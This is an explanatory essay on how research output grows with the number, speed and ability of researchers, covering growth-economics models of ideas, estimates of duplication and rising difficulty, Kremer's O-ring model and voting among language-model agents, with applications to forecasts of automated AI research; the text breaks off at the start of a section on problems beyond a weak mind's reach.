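# Diminishing returns to cognitive effort: how research output grows with the ability and the number of researchers

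## What does it mean for thinking to have diminishing returns?

Cognitive effort has diminishing returns when each additional amount of thinking brings less progress than the one before. The idea comes from the economics of growth. Incomes rise in the long run because people find new ideas, so economists want to know how many more ideas a country gets when it employs more researchers. In the last few years, a small group of economists and AI researchers has used models from growth economics to study AI development, where programs now do part of the research.

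One research problem is how to train a language model to the standard of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, with as little computing as possible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the training time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Suppose a laboratory with ten researchers wants to cut it by another factor of ten. It could hire ninety more researchers of similar ability. Hypothetically, it could keep the same ten but have them read, think and type ten times as fast. Or it could replace them with ten better researchers, who choose more informative experiments and notice things the old team would have missed.

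All of these put more thought into the problem, but there is no reason to expect them to increase research output equally. They differ in the number of minds, in serial speed (how fast one mind gets through steps that must follow one another) and in ability (how good one mind is at the work, regardless of speed or number). A human laboratory can hire more researchers or select better ones, but it can't hire researchers who think at ten times the normal speed. So most of what economists know about research concerns the number of researchers.

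"Diminishing returns" also covers two separate effects, which people often run together.

One source of diminishing returns is duplication. If a hundred people start on the GPT-2 problem at the same time, several will try the same trick, and rival teams will race for a result that only one of them needed to find. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The amount of duplication depends on how many people are working on the problem at a given moment.

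The other is rising difficulty, which depends on how far the work has already come. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Further gains take more work. In *Growth and Ideas* (2004), Charles Jones, a growth economist now at Stanford whose models underlie nearly everything in this field, compares this to fishing in a pond stocked with only a hundred fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. Old discoveries can also make today's researchers more productive, an effect Jones calls "standing on shoulders". Which effect is stronger varies from field to field.

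Rising difficulty and duplication of work can each occur without the other. Someone who works alone on one problem for forty years faces only rising difficulty, while many researchers who enter a new field at once face only duplication.

### Elasticity and the law of motion

Economists measure either effect with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay the same. If one percent more researchers make progress half a percent faster, the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is the same at every scale, the output is proportional to the input raised to that power. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the input multiplies the output by about 1.41, and it takes four times the input to double the output. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this relation is a straight line whose slope is the elasticity.

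The standard model of research has two such exponents, one for each kind of diminishing returns. It goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many growth models of that time implied that a bigger research workforce would make an economy grow faster, and Jones argued that the record of the industrialized countries contradicted them. The repaired law, in the notation now common in work on AI, is:

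dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the level of the technology. In the GPT-2 problem it could be the number of times less computing a training run needs than it did in 2019.
- dA/dt is the rate of progress, the amount by which A rises per unit of time.
- R is research effort, the total thinking applied to the problem in a given period, in units of a typical human researcher.
- λ, the parallel exponent, is the elasticity of progress with respect to simultaneous effort. Doubling R multiplies the rate of progress by 2 to the power λ. At λ = 1 there is no duplication at all; the further λ falls below 1, the more of the extra effort goes to waste.
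- β, the difficulty exponent, measures how quickly further improvement gets harder as A rises.
- δ is a constant that makes the units come out right.

Some papers divide both sides by A to write this law as a growth rate, (dA/dt)/A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β). *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) uses this form, as does *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a study of software progress by the research institute Epoch AI. This form makes β easier to interpret because, with the workforce fixed, every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). A third version replaces A^(1−β) with A^φ, so β = 1 − φ. Jones says he switches between the β and φ notations.

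The φ version does help with one confusion. "Ideas are getting harder to find" can mean that a fixed team adds fewer units of improvement each year, or only that it adds a smaller percentage. If β is above 1, both are true. If β is between 0 and 1, the team adds more units every year because it builds on earlier improvements, but the percentage growth rate still falls. Jones's rough values for β suggest that both cases occur in practice, with 0.2 for the density of computer chips and 3 for the US economy as a whole. A fixed team delivers the same percentage growth forever only if β = 0.

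### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred researchers improve a technology by 10% a year, starting from A = 1, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1. If the workforce grows a hundredfold, to 10,000, progress speeds up tenfold, because the square root of 100 is 10, and the technology starts to improve at 100% a year. Each researcher now contributes a tenth of what each contributed before, because of duplicated work, and this loss occurs as soon as the workforce grows.

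The effect of rising difficulty takes longer to show. With β = 1, the enlarged workforce adds one unit to A every year. After one year A is 2 and the growth rate has fallen to 50%. After four years A is 5 and the growth rate is 20%. After nine years A is 10 and the growth rate is 10%, the same as before the extra 9,900 researchers were hired, and it keeps falling from there. The original 100 researchers would have raised A only to 1.9 in those nine years. The hiring therefore led to a permanently higher level of technology, but only a temporary burst of growth.

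How long the burst lasts depends on β:

| β | Years until growth is back to 10% | A at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 100 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.5 | about 3.2 |

With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the laboratory needs four times as many researchers each time A doubles to keep growth from falling. Equivalently, each doubling of the number of researchers supports half a doubling of A, because λ/β is one half. This ratio is the returns to research, which writers on software call r. It also gives the long-run result for which economists know the model, that in steady growth A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. If the number of researchers stops growing, progress continues but keeps slowing.

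The two exponents also have different implications for timing. With the same numbers, ten people working for ten years get a little over three times as far as a hundred people working for one year, though both teams put in a hundred person-years. Anyone who wants the answer within a year has to use the larger team and accept that it gets less done per person-year.

### What a single number for research effort leaves out

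R is a single number that has to represent a whole workforce. If one researcher gets three times as much done as another, the usual method counts the first as three of the second. It follows that enough weak researchers always equal one strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By this method, some number of freshman computer-science majors would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds that implausible, which seems right. Some steps in research may be beyond a weaker researcher no matter how long they try, and in that case a thousand such researchers would be no closer to taking them.

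Even if the conversion were sound, applying the exponent to ability would be odd. If Radford is worth a hundred freshmen, he enters R as 100, and at λ = 0.5 the law gives him only ten times one freshman's output, as though one person could get in their own way as much as a hundred people get in each other's. Putting ability outside the exponent fixes this, but then ability no longer belongs in R.

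The same problem is clearer with speed. Suppose every member of a team becomes twice as fast and none of the work has to wait for a process that runs at a fixed speed. The team then does in six months exactly what it would have done in a year, including any duplicated work, so its rate of progress doubles. Doubling the headcount at the old speed gives only 1.41 times the progress. The assumption about waiting is demanding for AI research, where a single training run can take months. Still, doubling speed and doubling headcount have different effects, and recording both as "R has doubled" hides the difference.

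Economists have had a decent reason for ignoring differences in researchers' ability. Jones argues that growth in the quality of researchers probably could not substitute for growth in their number for long. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive and everybody gets twenty years of it, then researchers are more productive than unschooled workers by a fixed multiple, which does not compound from one generation to the next. When average ability changes that slowly, the number of researchers is a fair proxy for research effort.

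A larger population also tends to have better top researchers, because people differ in ability. William Petty, an early writer on taxation whom Jones quotes, observed in 1682 that one is more likely to find an "ingenious curious man" among 4 million people than among 400. Part of the apparent benefit of having more researchers may therefore come from a few exceptional ones. A million copies of one program would not include such outliers, or at least not in the way that a million people might.

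### Why the answer matters for AI

With software, all of the options in the GPT-2 example are available, since a developer can copy a program, run it faster or train a better one. Such programs may also do research on their own successors. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that soon after AI systems can do all of AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human AI researchers today.

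Full automation changes R in the law of motion. With a human workforce, R is set outside the model by how many people there are and how many of them go into research. For full automation, Epoch AI replaces R with the stock of computing power multiplied by A, where A now stands for the research hours that a given amount of computing yields when AI systems run on it. Better software then means more researchers, who make better software. A higher A raises research effort but also, through β, makes the next improvement harder, and whether growth dies out or accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

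Eth and Davidson report OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed to run an image recognition system of constant quality fell to an eighteenth between 2012 and 2017. A similar fall for AI researchers would let eighteen times as many of them run on the same chips. At λ = 0.5, that would make research a bit more than four times as fast, before accounting for its rising difficulty. This is a gain in efficiency, since the same work takes less computing. Eth and Davidson distinguish it from a gain in capability, where a new system does things that no earlier system could, and they concede that gains in capability are much harder to measure. Epoch AI's substitution converts efficiency gains into more researchers, but it has no obvious way to represent a researcher of a new kind, which is the same problem as in the example of Radford and the freshmen.

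The idea that machines might improve machines is much older than these models. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), which imagines building a machine with the mind of a "baby Newton", educating it, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected electronic parts to run about a million times as fast as neurons, and machines to be linked so closely that whether they counted as one or several would be a matter of definition. The paper covers ability, speed and numbers without separating them or giving a rate of return on any of them.

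The famous version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work could design even better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind. Cunningham and colleagues quote that sentence to dispute the word "unquestionably". Each machine may well design a better one while progress still slows, because each improvement is harder to find than the last and the extra intelligence does not make up the difference.

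## How much faster does research go when more people do it?

Growth economists often assume that a field with twice as many researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to λ = 0.75. This figure is more a convention than a measurement. There are good reasons to think that λ is below 1, and in several fields progress now takes far more people than it used to. But both duplication and rising difficulty contribute to that increase, and economists can rarely separate the two effects.

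### Why extra researchers add less than their share

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office. If one of them had worked on something else, the world would still have had the telephone at about the same time.

A toy calculation shows how fast this duplication can grow. Suppose a field has a hundred promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random. On average, ten researchers will try 9.6 different ideas, a hundred will try 63, and a thousand will try nearly all of them. The first tenfold increase in staff multiplies the number of ideas tried by 6.6, and the second by less than 1.6. Real researchers talk to each other and can avoid crowded problems, which reduces the overlap, but patents and prizes reward whoever is first, which draws people to the same few problems.

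Working together also takes time. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which became known as Brooks's law. Newcomers need training from the people who are already behind schedule, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who may need to communicate, so a team of 5 has 10 pairs and a team of 50 has 1,225.

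Suppose everyone works forty hours a week and spends half an hour of that coordinating with each teammate. In a team of 5, each person spends two hours a week on coordination, which leaves the team 190 hours for other work. In a team of 50, each person spends 24.5 hours on it, which leaves the team 775 hours. The larger team has ten times the staff but does only about four times the work. A team of 40 would have 820 hours left, so adding the last ten people reduces the total work done.

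This arithmetic applies to a single project in which everyone depends on everyone else. A whole field can avoid most of that coordination by splitting into small groups that read each other's papers, and small groups may also do a different kind of work. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They counted a work as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing its predecessors, which suggests that it had replaced them. Small teams produced more disruptive work on average, while large teams more often extended recent and popular ideas. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so who joins each kind of team doesn't fully explain it. Adding researchers can mean bigger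 teams or more teams, and a single λ averages over the two.

As a field advances, newcomers also have more to learn before they can contribute, which the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones whose models appear in the previous section) calls the burden of knowledge. They have to study longer or specialize more narrowly, and narrow specialists need larger teams to cover the same ground. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the usual evidence for this: innovators make their first big contribution later in life, fewer of them work across several fields, and papers have more authors and longer lists of references. The evidence on age is more mixed for patents than for academic work.

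Strictly speaking, the burden of knowledge belongs with β, because it depends on how far the field has advanced. But it also makes expansion expensive, since a field that doubles its staff has to pay for twice as many years of training. Copies of a trained program would not need to be trained again.

The same analysis looks for the burden in AI research, using 5,186 technical papers published between 1983 and 2023 in twelve long-standing journals and conferences, plus 1,422 frequently cited preprints. The average numbers of authors and references both rose, and they rose faster among the preprints. A commenter replied that publishing habits could explain all of this, since graduate students now have to produce more papers and can do so by collaborating more. The commenter also suspected, without having figures to hand, that the number of AI papers has grown faster than the number of AI researchers,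 which would look more like ideas getting easier to find. The author conceded that the original wording was too strong and called the result a weak update on a strong prior. That seems about right, because author counts reflect how people organize research more than how much progress each person makes.

### How much more effort does progress take now?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure progress per researcher. They divide progress by research effort and see whether the ratio, which they call research productivity, changes over time. They mostly measure effort as spending on research and development divided by the wage of highly educated workers. This gives an "effective number of researchers", in which a laboratory that pays double for better people counts as having more of them. For medicine, they measure effort by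 the number of publications and clinical trials instead.

| Field | Measure of progress | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Percentage growth in transistors per chip, about 35% a year | The same rate of doubling takes over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s |
| Crops | Percentage growth in yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | Research on corn and soybean seeds rose more than twentyfold from 1969 to 2009 with no matching acceleration in yields |
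| Medicine | Years of life saved from cancers and heart disease | Research productivity fell by a factor between 1.2 and 25.3, depending on the disease and the measure of effort |
| US economy | Percentage growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) | Effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant |

Effort has risen a great deal in every case, and progress has not sped up to match, so there is little doubt that research productivity has fallen. The size of the decline is less certain because it depends on what counts as a constant amount of progress.

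### Do percentages build in the answer?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show that the same chip data can imply either falling or rising productivity, depending on how ideas are measured. From 1971 to 2014 the number of researchers rose 18-fold and the percentage growth in transistors stayed the same, so each researcher's contribution in percentage terms fell to an eighteenth of what it had been. But the number of transistors the industry added to a chip each year rose about 1.16 million-fold. If an idea is something that adds a fixed number of transistors, each researcher became about 64,000 times more productive.

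Both results are also consistent with the same law of motion. If we assume λ = 1 for simplicity, A^β must have risen 18-fold, because effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed constant. The technology improved about 1.16 million-fold, so β is about 0.2, the value Charles Jones gives for chips. With β between 0 and 1, the law predicts both results, only one of which is that ideas are getting harder to find.

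The criticism matters more when people compare fields. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in chips and crops in percentages but progress in medicine in years of life, because life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues object that if analysts choose whichever measure makes past progress look steady, measured productivity has to fall whenever the number of researchers rises. For life expectancy overall, using percentages gives a 1.9-fold decline in research productivity. If one assumes instead that each further year of life takes more ideas than the last, with life expectancy as the logarithm of the number of ideas, productivity rises 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006. β therefore has meaning only relative to the units of A, and one can learn very little about a β for training efficiency from a β for crop yields.

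Bloom and colleagues partly accept the point. They write that their definition of an idea is convenient, and that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

Another version of the objection concerns the whole economy. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) argues that productivity grows by a constant amount, rather than by the roughly constant percentage that most growth models assume. If US productivity is set to 1 in 1947, it rises by about 0.0245 every year. Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the data up to 1983 and used each to predict the years from 1984 to 2019. The straight line did much better. It also did better in all 23 countries with data from 1890 to 2019, where the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido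 and Philippon (2026) found that a Bayesian estimate on US data favoured the additive model even when they gave it low prior odds.

If they are right, the falling percentage growth rate is expected and doesn't by itself indicate that anything has gone wrong with research. At β = 1, the law of motion gives constant additions by a constant workforce.

But the number of researchers did not stay constant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI might speed up technology in general, cites Bloom and colleagues for a roughly twentyfold rise in the effective number of researchers since 1930. Philippon finds that the yearly additions to US productivity have stayed the same size since about then. Each researcher therefore adds about a twentieth as much as in 1930, even in absolute units. Philippon acknowledges the problem and mentions two possible answers. One, from the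 economist Alwyn Young, is that a bigger population develops more kinds of products, so the research effort per product need not rise. The other is to assume strongly decreasing returns to producing ideas, which concedes that returns diminish. The objection therefore changes the size of the decline for the economy as a whole but doesn't eliminate it.

Productivity may not grow in a straight line over longer periods. In Philippon's own historical analysis, the amount added to productivity each year jumps around 1830 and again around 1930. A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a critique that finds exponential curves better for long-run trends and attributes the straight line's recent success to how the two models treat random error.

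Some newer work questions whether productivity growth measures ideas at all. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that American firms get more patents per unit of research input than they used to, but grow less for a given growth in patents. Patent counts are an unreliable measure of ideas, since a firm can file several patents for one invention. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, finds that the returns to a firm's own research rose sharply. It attributes the weak overall growth to faster obsolescence and fiercer technological rivalry. On this account, firms find plenty of ideas but make each other's ideas worthless sooner. If rivalry explains much of the decline, some research effort is wasted because of other people's research, and ideas may not be getting harder to find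 as fast as the productivity figures suggest.

### Which values of λ do people use?

For a number that appears in so many forecasts, λ has a thin basis.

- Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 in their main calculations for the whole economy, as a simplifying assumption.
- They also try λ = 0.75. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adopts this value and calls it conservative.
- Charles Jones and John Williams, in work that the same paper cites, provide some evidence that λ is above 0.5.
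- Forecasters of AI progress sometimes go down to 0.4 as a harsh case. That figure seems to come from studies of software engineering, where the cost of coordination is high.

The choice of λ matters a lot for large expansions. With 50 times the staff, research goes 4.8 times as fast at λ = 0.4 and 18.8 times as fast at λ = 0.75. A laboratory trying to do a decade's work in one year needs a tenfold speedup, so it would succeed only at the higher value, and only if the work got no harder along the way.

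Estimates of λ from human research may be too low for AI. The most talented people tend to go into research first, so as the profession expands, the average newcomer is less able than existing researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that this explains around half of what looks like duplication. If λ appears to be 0.75 and half of the shortfall from 1 comes from declining average ability, the corrected value is about 0.875, and 50 times as many researchers would make research go about 31 times as fast. Copies of one AI system don't get less able as their number grows. But they might duplicate each other's work more than humans do, because they have the same habits of thought, and Ekerdt and Wu's correction doesn't account for that.

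### Why the data rarely separate λ from β

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that, across the whole economy, the research workforce grows by a steady 4% a year and productivity by 1.25%. By the steady-growth rule from the previous section, λ/β must then be about 0.31. The data can't determine λ on its own, because a lot of duplication with moderately rising difficulty would produce the same history as no duplication with steeply rising difficulty. For 1930 to 2015, Bloom and colleagues get β = 3.1 if they assume λ = 1, and β = 2.4 if they assume λ = 0.75.

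For a slowly growing workforce this hardly matters, since the forecast depends on the ratio. For a sudden expansion it matters enormously:

| λ | β that fits about the same history | Pace right after a sudden hundredfold rise in effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 32 times |
| 0.4 | about 1.25 | 6 times |

(The last β comes from keeping the ratio the same.)

The effective number of researchers and the level of technology have both risen smoothly for most of a century, so even a careful regression can't show which of them held progress back. A sudden jump in the number of researchers would help, because its effect could be measured before the technology changed much.

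Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger studied Jewish chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States. They found that American patenting rose by about 31% in the émigrés' fields, which suggests that newcomers can make a field more productive. George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the arrival of Soviet mathematicians after 1992 and found that American mathematicians who worked on the same topics published less afterwards. There was little sign that total output grew much, which suggests that the newcomers' work came close to completely displacing work that American mathematicians would otherwise have published.

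Neither case gives a value of λ that would be safe to use elsewhere. The émigré chemists included some of the best in the world, so the ability of researchers changed along with their number. In mathematics, university posts and journal pages were limited, which would restrict published output even if the newcomers had plenty of new theorems.

### Power law or logarithm?

There's no strong reason to expect the exponent λ to be the same at every scale, although the argument so far has assumed it is. In the toy example of a hundred ideas, λ falls from about 0.8 between ten and a hundred researchers to about 0.2 between a hundred and a thousand. In the example of weekly coordination, it eventually turns negative.

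*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates how much research effort would have to grow to produce a century's worth of technological progress, at the usual rate, in ten years. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, effort would have to rise about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year. In the paper's conservative scenario for AI, it rises ten million-fold, which gives more than three hundred years' worth of progress.

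A footnote then replaces the power law with a logarithm, an idea credited to Phil Trammell. The reasoning is that a growing population of AI researchers would first take on the work that is easiest to divide. The remaining work would be harder and harder to divide, until an additional researcher could do almost nothing except wait for experiments that have to happen one after another.

In the footnote's formula, the growth rate of technology equals θ · ln(S), where S is research effort and θ is a constant. The formula leaves out rising difficulty. The elasticity of ln(S) is 1/ln(S), so to match λ = 0.75 today, S must be measured in units that make ln(S) equal to 4/3. Multiplying S by ten million adds about 16.1 to ln(S), bringing it to about 17.5 and making progress about 13 times as fast as today. Under the power law, also without rising difficulty, progress would be about 178,000 times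 as fast.

The two formulas agree about small changes and disagree wildly about large ones:

| Increase in effort | Pace, λ = 0.4 | Pace, λ = 0.75 | Pace, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 2.5 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 50 times | 4.8 | 18.8 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 16 | 178 | 6.2 |
| 10 million times | 631 | 178,000 | 13 |

Making a century of progress in a decade requires ten times the usual pace. The paper describes the logarithmic result of thirteen times as just above that threshold, but says the case is no longer clear, especially when rising difficulty is put back in the model. The case is probably weaker than that, because thirteen times is the pace at the end of the decade, when effort has finished growing. If effort grows at a steady rate throughout, the average pace over the ten years is about seven times today's, and the decade brings about seventy years'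 worth of progress.

The logarithm isn't well supported either. It is one plausible shape among many, and the limit it implies may be too strict for fields like mathematics, where researchers rarely have to wait for experiments. The table shows that evidence does little to determine the choice between shapes. For a doubling of effort, all three columns give between 1.3 and 1.7, and the errors in any historical measure of research productivity are larger than the differences between them. For a thousandfold increase, the columns range from 6 to 178.

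A thousandfold increase is also far larger than any on record. Bloom and colleagues estimate that American research effort has grown 4.3% a year since 1930, and at that rate a thousandfold increase would take about 160 years. In that time universities can train people, firms can reorganize, and new fields can open up to absorb the extra staff. Estimates of λ based on slow growth include the effects of these adjustments. If a thousand times as many researchers arrived within a year or two, as AI copies might, they would have to work on existing problems with existing laboratories and computers.

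## Can many weaker minds replace a few stronger ones?

The answer depends on how individual contributions combine. A few dozen freshmen would outdo Alec Radford at labelling ten thousand images, even if no number of them could replace him in designing the first GPT model. Research includes both kinds of work and several kinds in between, so how many weaker researchers it takes to match a stronger one varies by task, even within one project.

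### When contributions add up

Suppose a laboratory has 12,000 answers from a language model to grade. A strong grader gets through 60 an hour and a weak one 20. Three weak graders then do the work of one strong grader, so thirty weak graders or ten strong ones would finish in 20 hours. The laboratory should hire whoever costs less per answer.

The psychologist Ivan Steiner, who sorted group tasks by how the members' inputs combine, called this kind additive. *Task performance*, a set of teaching notes on his typology, gives the rule for additive tasks as "the more, the merrier". The economist Garett Jones calls the part of the economy that works this way the foolproof sector, with cleaning and gardening as examples. *O-ring and foolproof sectors* explains that low skill makes such work less efficient but doesn't ruin the product, so a couple of low-skill workers can replace a high-skill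 one.

Averaging can also let many weak forecasters match one expert. If each forecaster is typically off by 10 points and their errors are independent, the average of 25 forecasts is typically off by only 2, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts. But if all the forecasters also lean 3 points in the same direction, adding more of them can't bring the average's typical error below 3. Copies of one AI system think alike, so shared errors are a bigger concern with them than with a crowd of people.

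### The best of many tries

In a lot of research, most attempts fail and only the best one counts. A laboratory that tests a hundred ways to speed up a program keeps only the fastest. Steiner called such tasks disjunctive, and on them a group should do about as well as its best member.

We can estimate how good the best of many attempts will be by assuming that their quality follows a bell curve and measuring it in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the average attempt.

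| Number of tries | Expected quality of the best |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 |

The first hundred tries gain 2.5 standard deviations, and the next 999,900 gain another 2.4. If each try succeeds with a small probability p, it takes about 0.69/p tries to have an even chance of at least one success. A single try exceeds 6 standard deviations about once in a billion times, so it takes about 700 million tries to have an even chance of getting one that high.

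If a strong mind's average attempt is 3 standard deviations better than a weak mind's, the weak mind needs about 450 attempts to match one by the strong mind. The best of a hundred attempts by the strong mind is about 5.5 standard deviations above the weak mind's average. To match that, the weak mind needs roughly 30 million attempts, or 300,000 for each attempt by the strong mind. The number of weak attempts needed to replace each strong one therefore grows as the goal gets more ambitious.

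These figures depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If the weak mind's attempts were twice as variable, a result at 6 would be only 3 standard deviations away, and about 500 tries would give an even chance of reaching it, instead of 700 million. An erratic mind can therefore be more useful here than a consistent one. Some distributions also have a much fatter upper tail than the bell curve. If the chance of a result above size x falls in proportion to 1/x², the best of N tries grows with the square root of N, which is the same as a parallel exponent of 0.5. Choosing between a power law and something closer to a logarithm, which matters a great deal for large expansions, therefore depends partly on a guess about how often extraordinary ideas turn up.

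Someone also has to recognize the best attempt. If random error in a judge's scores varies as much as the attempts' true quality, the top-scored attempt out of a million will on average be only 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.9 if the judge made no errors. A judge who can't tell the attempts apart does no better than picking at random. Reading 700 million attempts at one minute each would take one full-time judge nearly 6,000 years.

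In mathematics, a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) cites a language-model system that in January 2026 produced a Lean proof resolving one of Paul Erdős's open problems. With such a checker, a thousand wrong proofs do little harm as long as one is right. There is no such checker for a proposed research agenda, and a weak mind is likely to judge an agenda poorly.

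### Chains of steps

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, but it exploded because one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, failed in the cold. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) built a theory of production on cases like this, in which one mistake can ruin the whole product.

In the model, a product requires n tasks. A worker's skill q is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task on average, so a q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining everything. Leaving capital aside, expected output is:

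q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × n × B

B is the output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. Because the model multiplies workers' skills together, a firm can't make up for a bad worker by hiring a second bad worker. Kremer's examples are advertising copywriters, chefs and quarterbacks, where two mediocre ones don't equal a good one. He deliberately departs from the usual method, which counts a better worker as several ordinary ones.

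Small differences in reliability compound over a long chain of steps. Workers who are 99% reliable at each step complete twenty steps without a mistake 82% of the time. At 90% they succeed 12% of the time, and at 50% about once in a million attempts. In another of Kremer's examples, halving everyone's skill at two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, cuts output by 75%. The benefit of extra skill at every other task falls by the same proportion, since a better designer achieves little if the machines keep breaking.

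Because skills multiply, firms also have a reason to put their best people together. Suppose two products require two tasks each, and four workers have skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Pairing like with like gives 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 good products on average, while mixed pairs give only 0.90. So a laboratory that runs long chains of steps without checks should use its strongest minds at every step and not add weaker ones anywhere.

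But most research projects have some checks. Kremer considers a version of his model with separate stages, in which workers who notice a mistake stop before wasting more effort on a spoiled product. The most skilled workers go to the last stages, where a mistake destroys the most valuable work. In Rembrandt's workshop, for example, one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if the result was acceptable. Kremer also mentions backups, such as a second pilot in an aeroplane, and suggests that letting firms choose how many workers to put on a task may help reconcile his model with the usual one.

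Retrying failed steps greatly narrows the gap between strong and weak workers if a checker catches every mistake immediately. A worker who is right half the time then needs two attempts per step on average, or 40 for the whole 20-step chain, while a 99% reliable worker needs about 20. Without the checks, the weak worker would need about a million runs through the whole chain to get one without a mistake. Perfect checking therefore makes the work close to additive, with two weak workers getting about as much done as one strong one.

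If no checker exists, several workers can do the same step and vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a rule under which the agents keep voting until one answer leads by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with each other (the worst case), the winner is right with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

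Here is what this does for a chain of twenty steps:

| Reliability per attempt | One attempt per step | Two attempts, perfect checker | Voting with a lead of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% | 97% |
| 50% | 1 in a million | 0.3% | 1 in a million |

When weak workers are each right 90% of the time, voting makes them more reliable as a group than a single worker who is right 99% of the time, and it takes fewer than four attempts per step on average. Voting amplifies whichever answer is most common, so it doesn't help when workers are right 50% of the time and makes results worse when they are right less often than that.

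Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They used separate calls to a small, cheap OpenAI model for each move, and gave it only the current position, the previous move and the strategy. A model that makes one error per thousand moves would almost certainly fail within the first ten thousand. The system made every move correctly when an answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted.

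Meyerson and colleagues also derive that the lead required to win the vote grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times as long costs somewhat more than a thousand times as much. Splitting the work finely is essential, however, because two agents' answers count as the same vote only if every move matches. At 90% reliability per move, their formula implies that giving each agent ten moves in a row would multiply the cost by about 2.6, and a hundred moves would multiply it by tens of thousands.

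Voting also requires agents to make different mistakes. In two runs over the same 10,000 positions, the model got no position wrong both times. Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which tended to appear when the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This removed some of the errors that agents shared. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The experiment shows that weak minds can carry out a very long plan, which many people doubted. It leaves open whether they could have found the plan, because every agent received the strategy in its instructions. Meyerson and colleagues did this to separate execution from insight. Neither voting nor retrying will complete a chain that contains even one step a weak mind always gets wrong.

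### Problems beyond a weak mind's reach

The reach of a mind is the hardest idea or task it can manage, however long it tries. In practice this limit is approximate. A mind that finds an idea once in a trillion tries could find it eventually, but no laboratory will fund that many, so for planning purposes the idea is out of reach.

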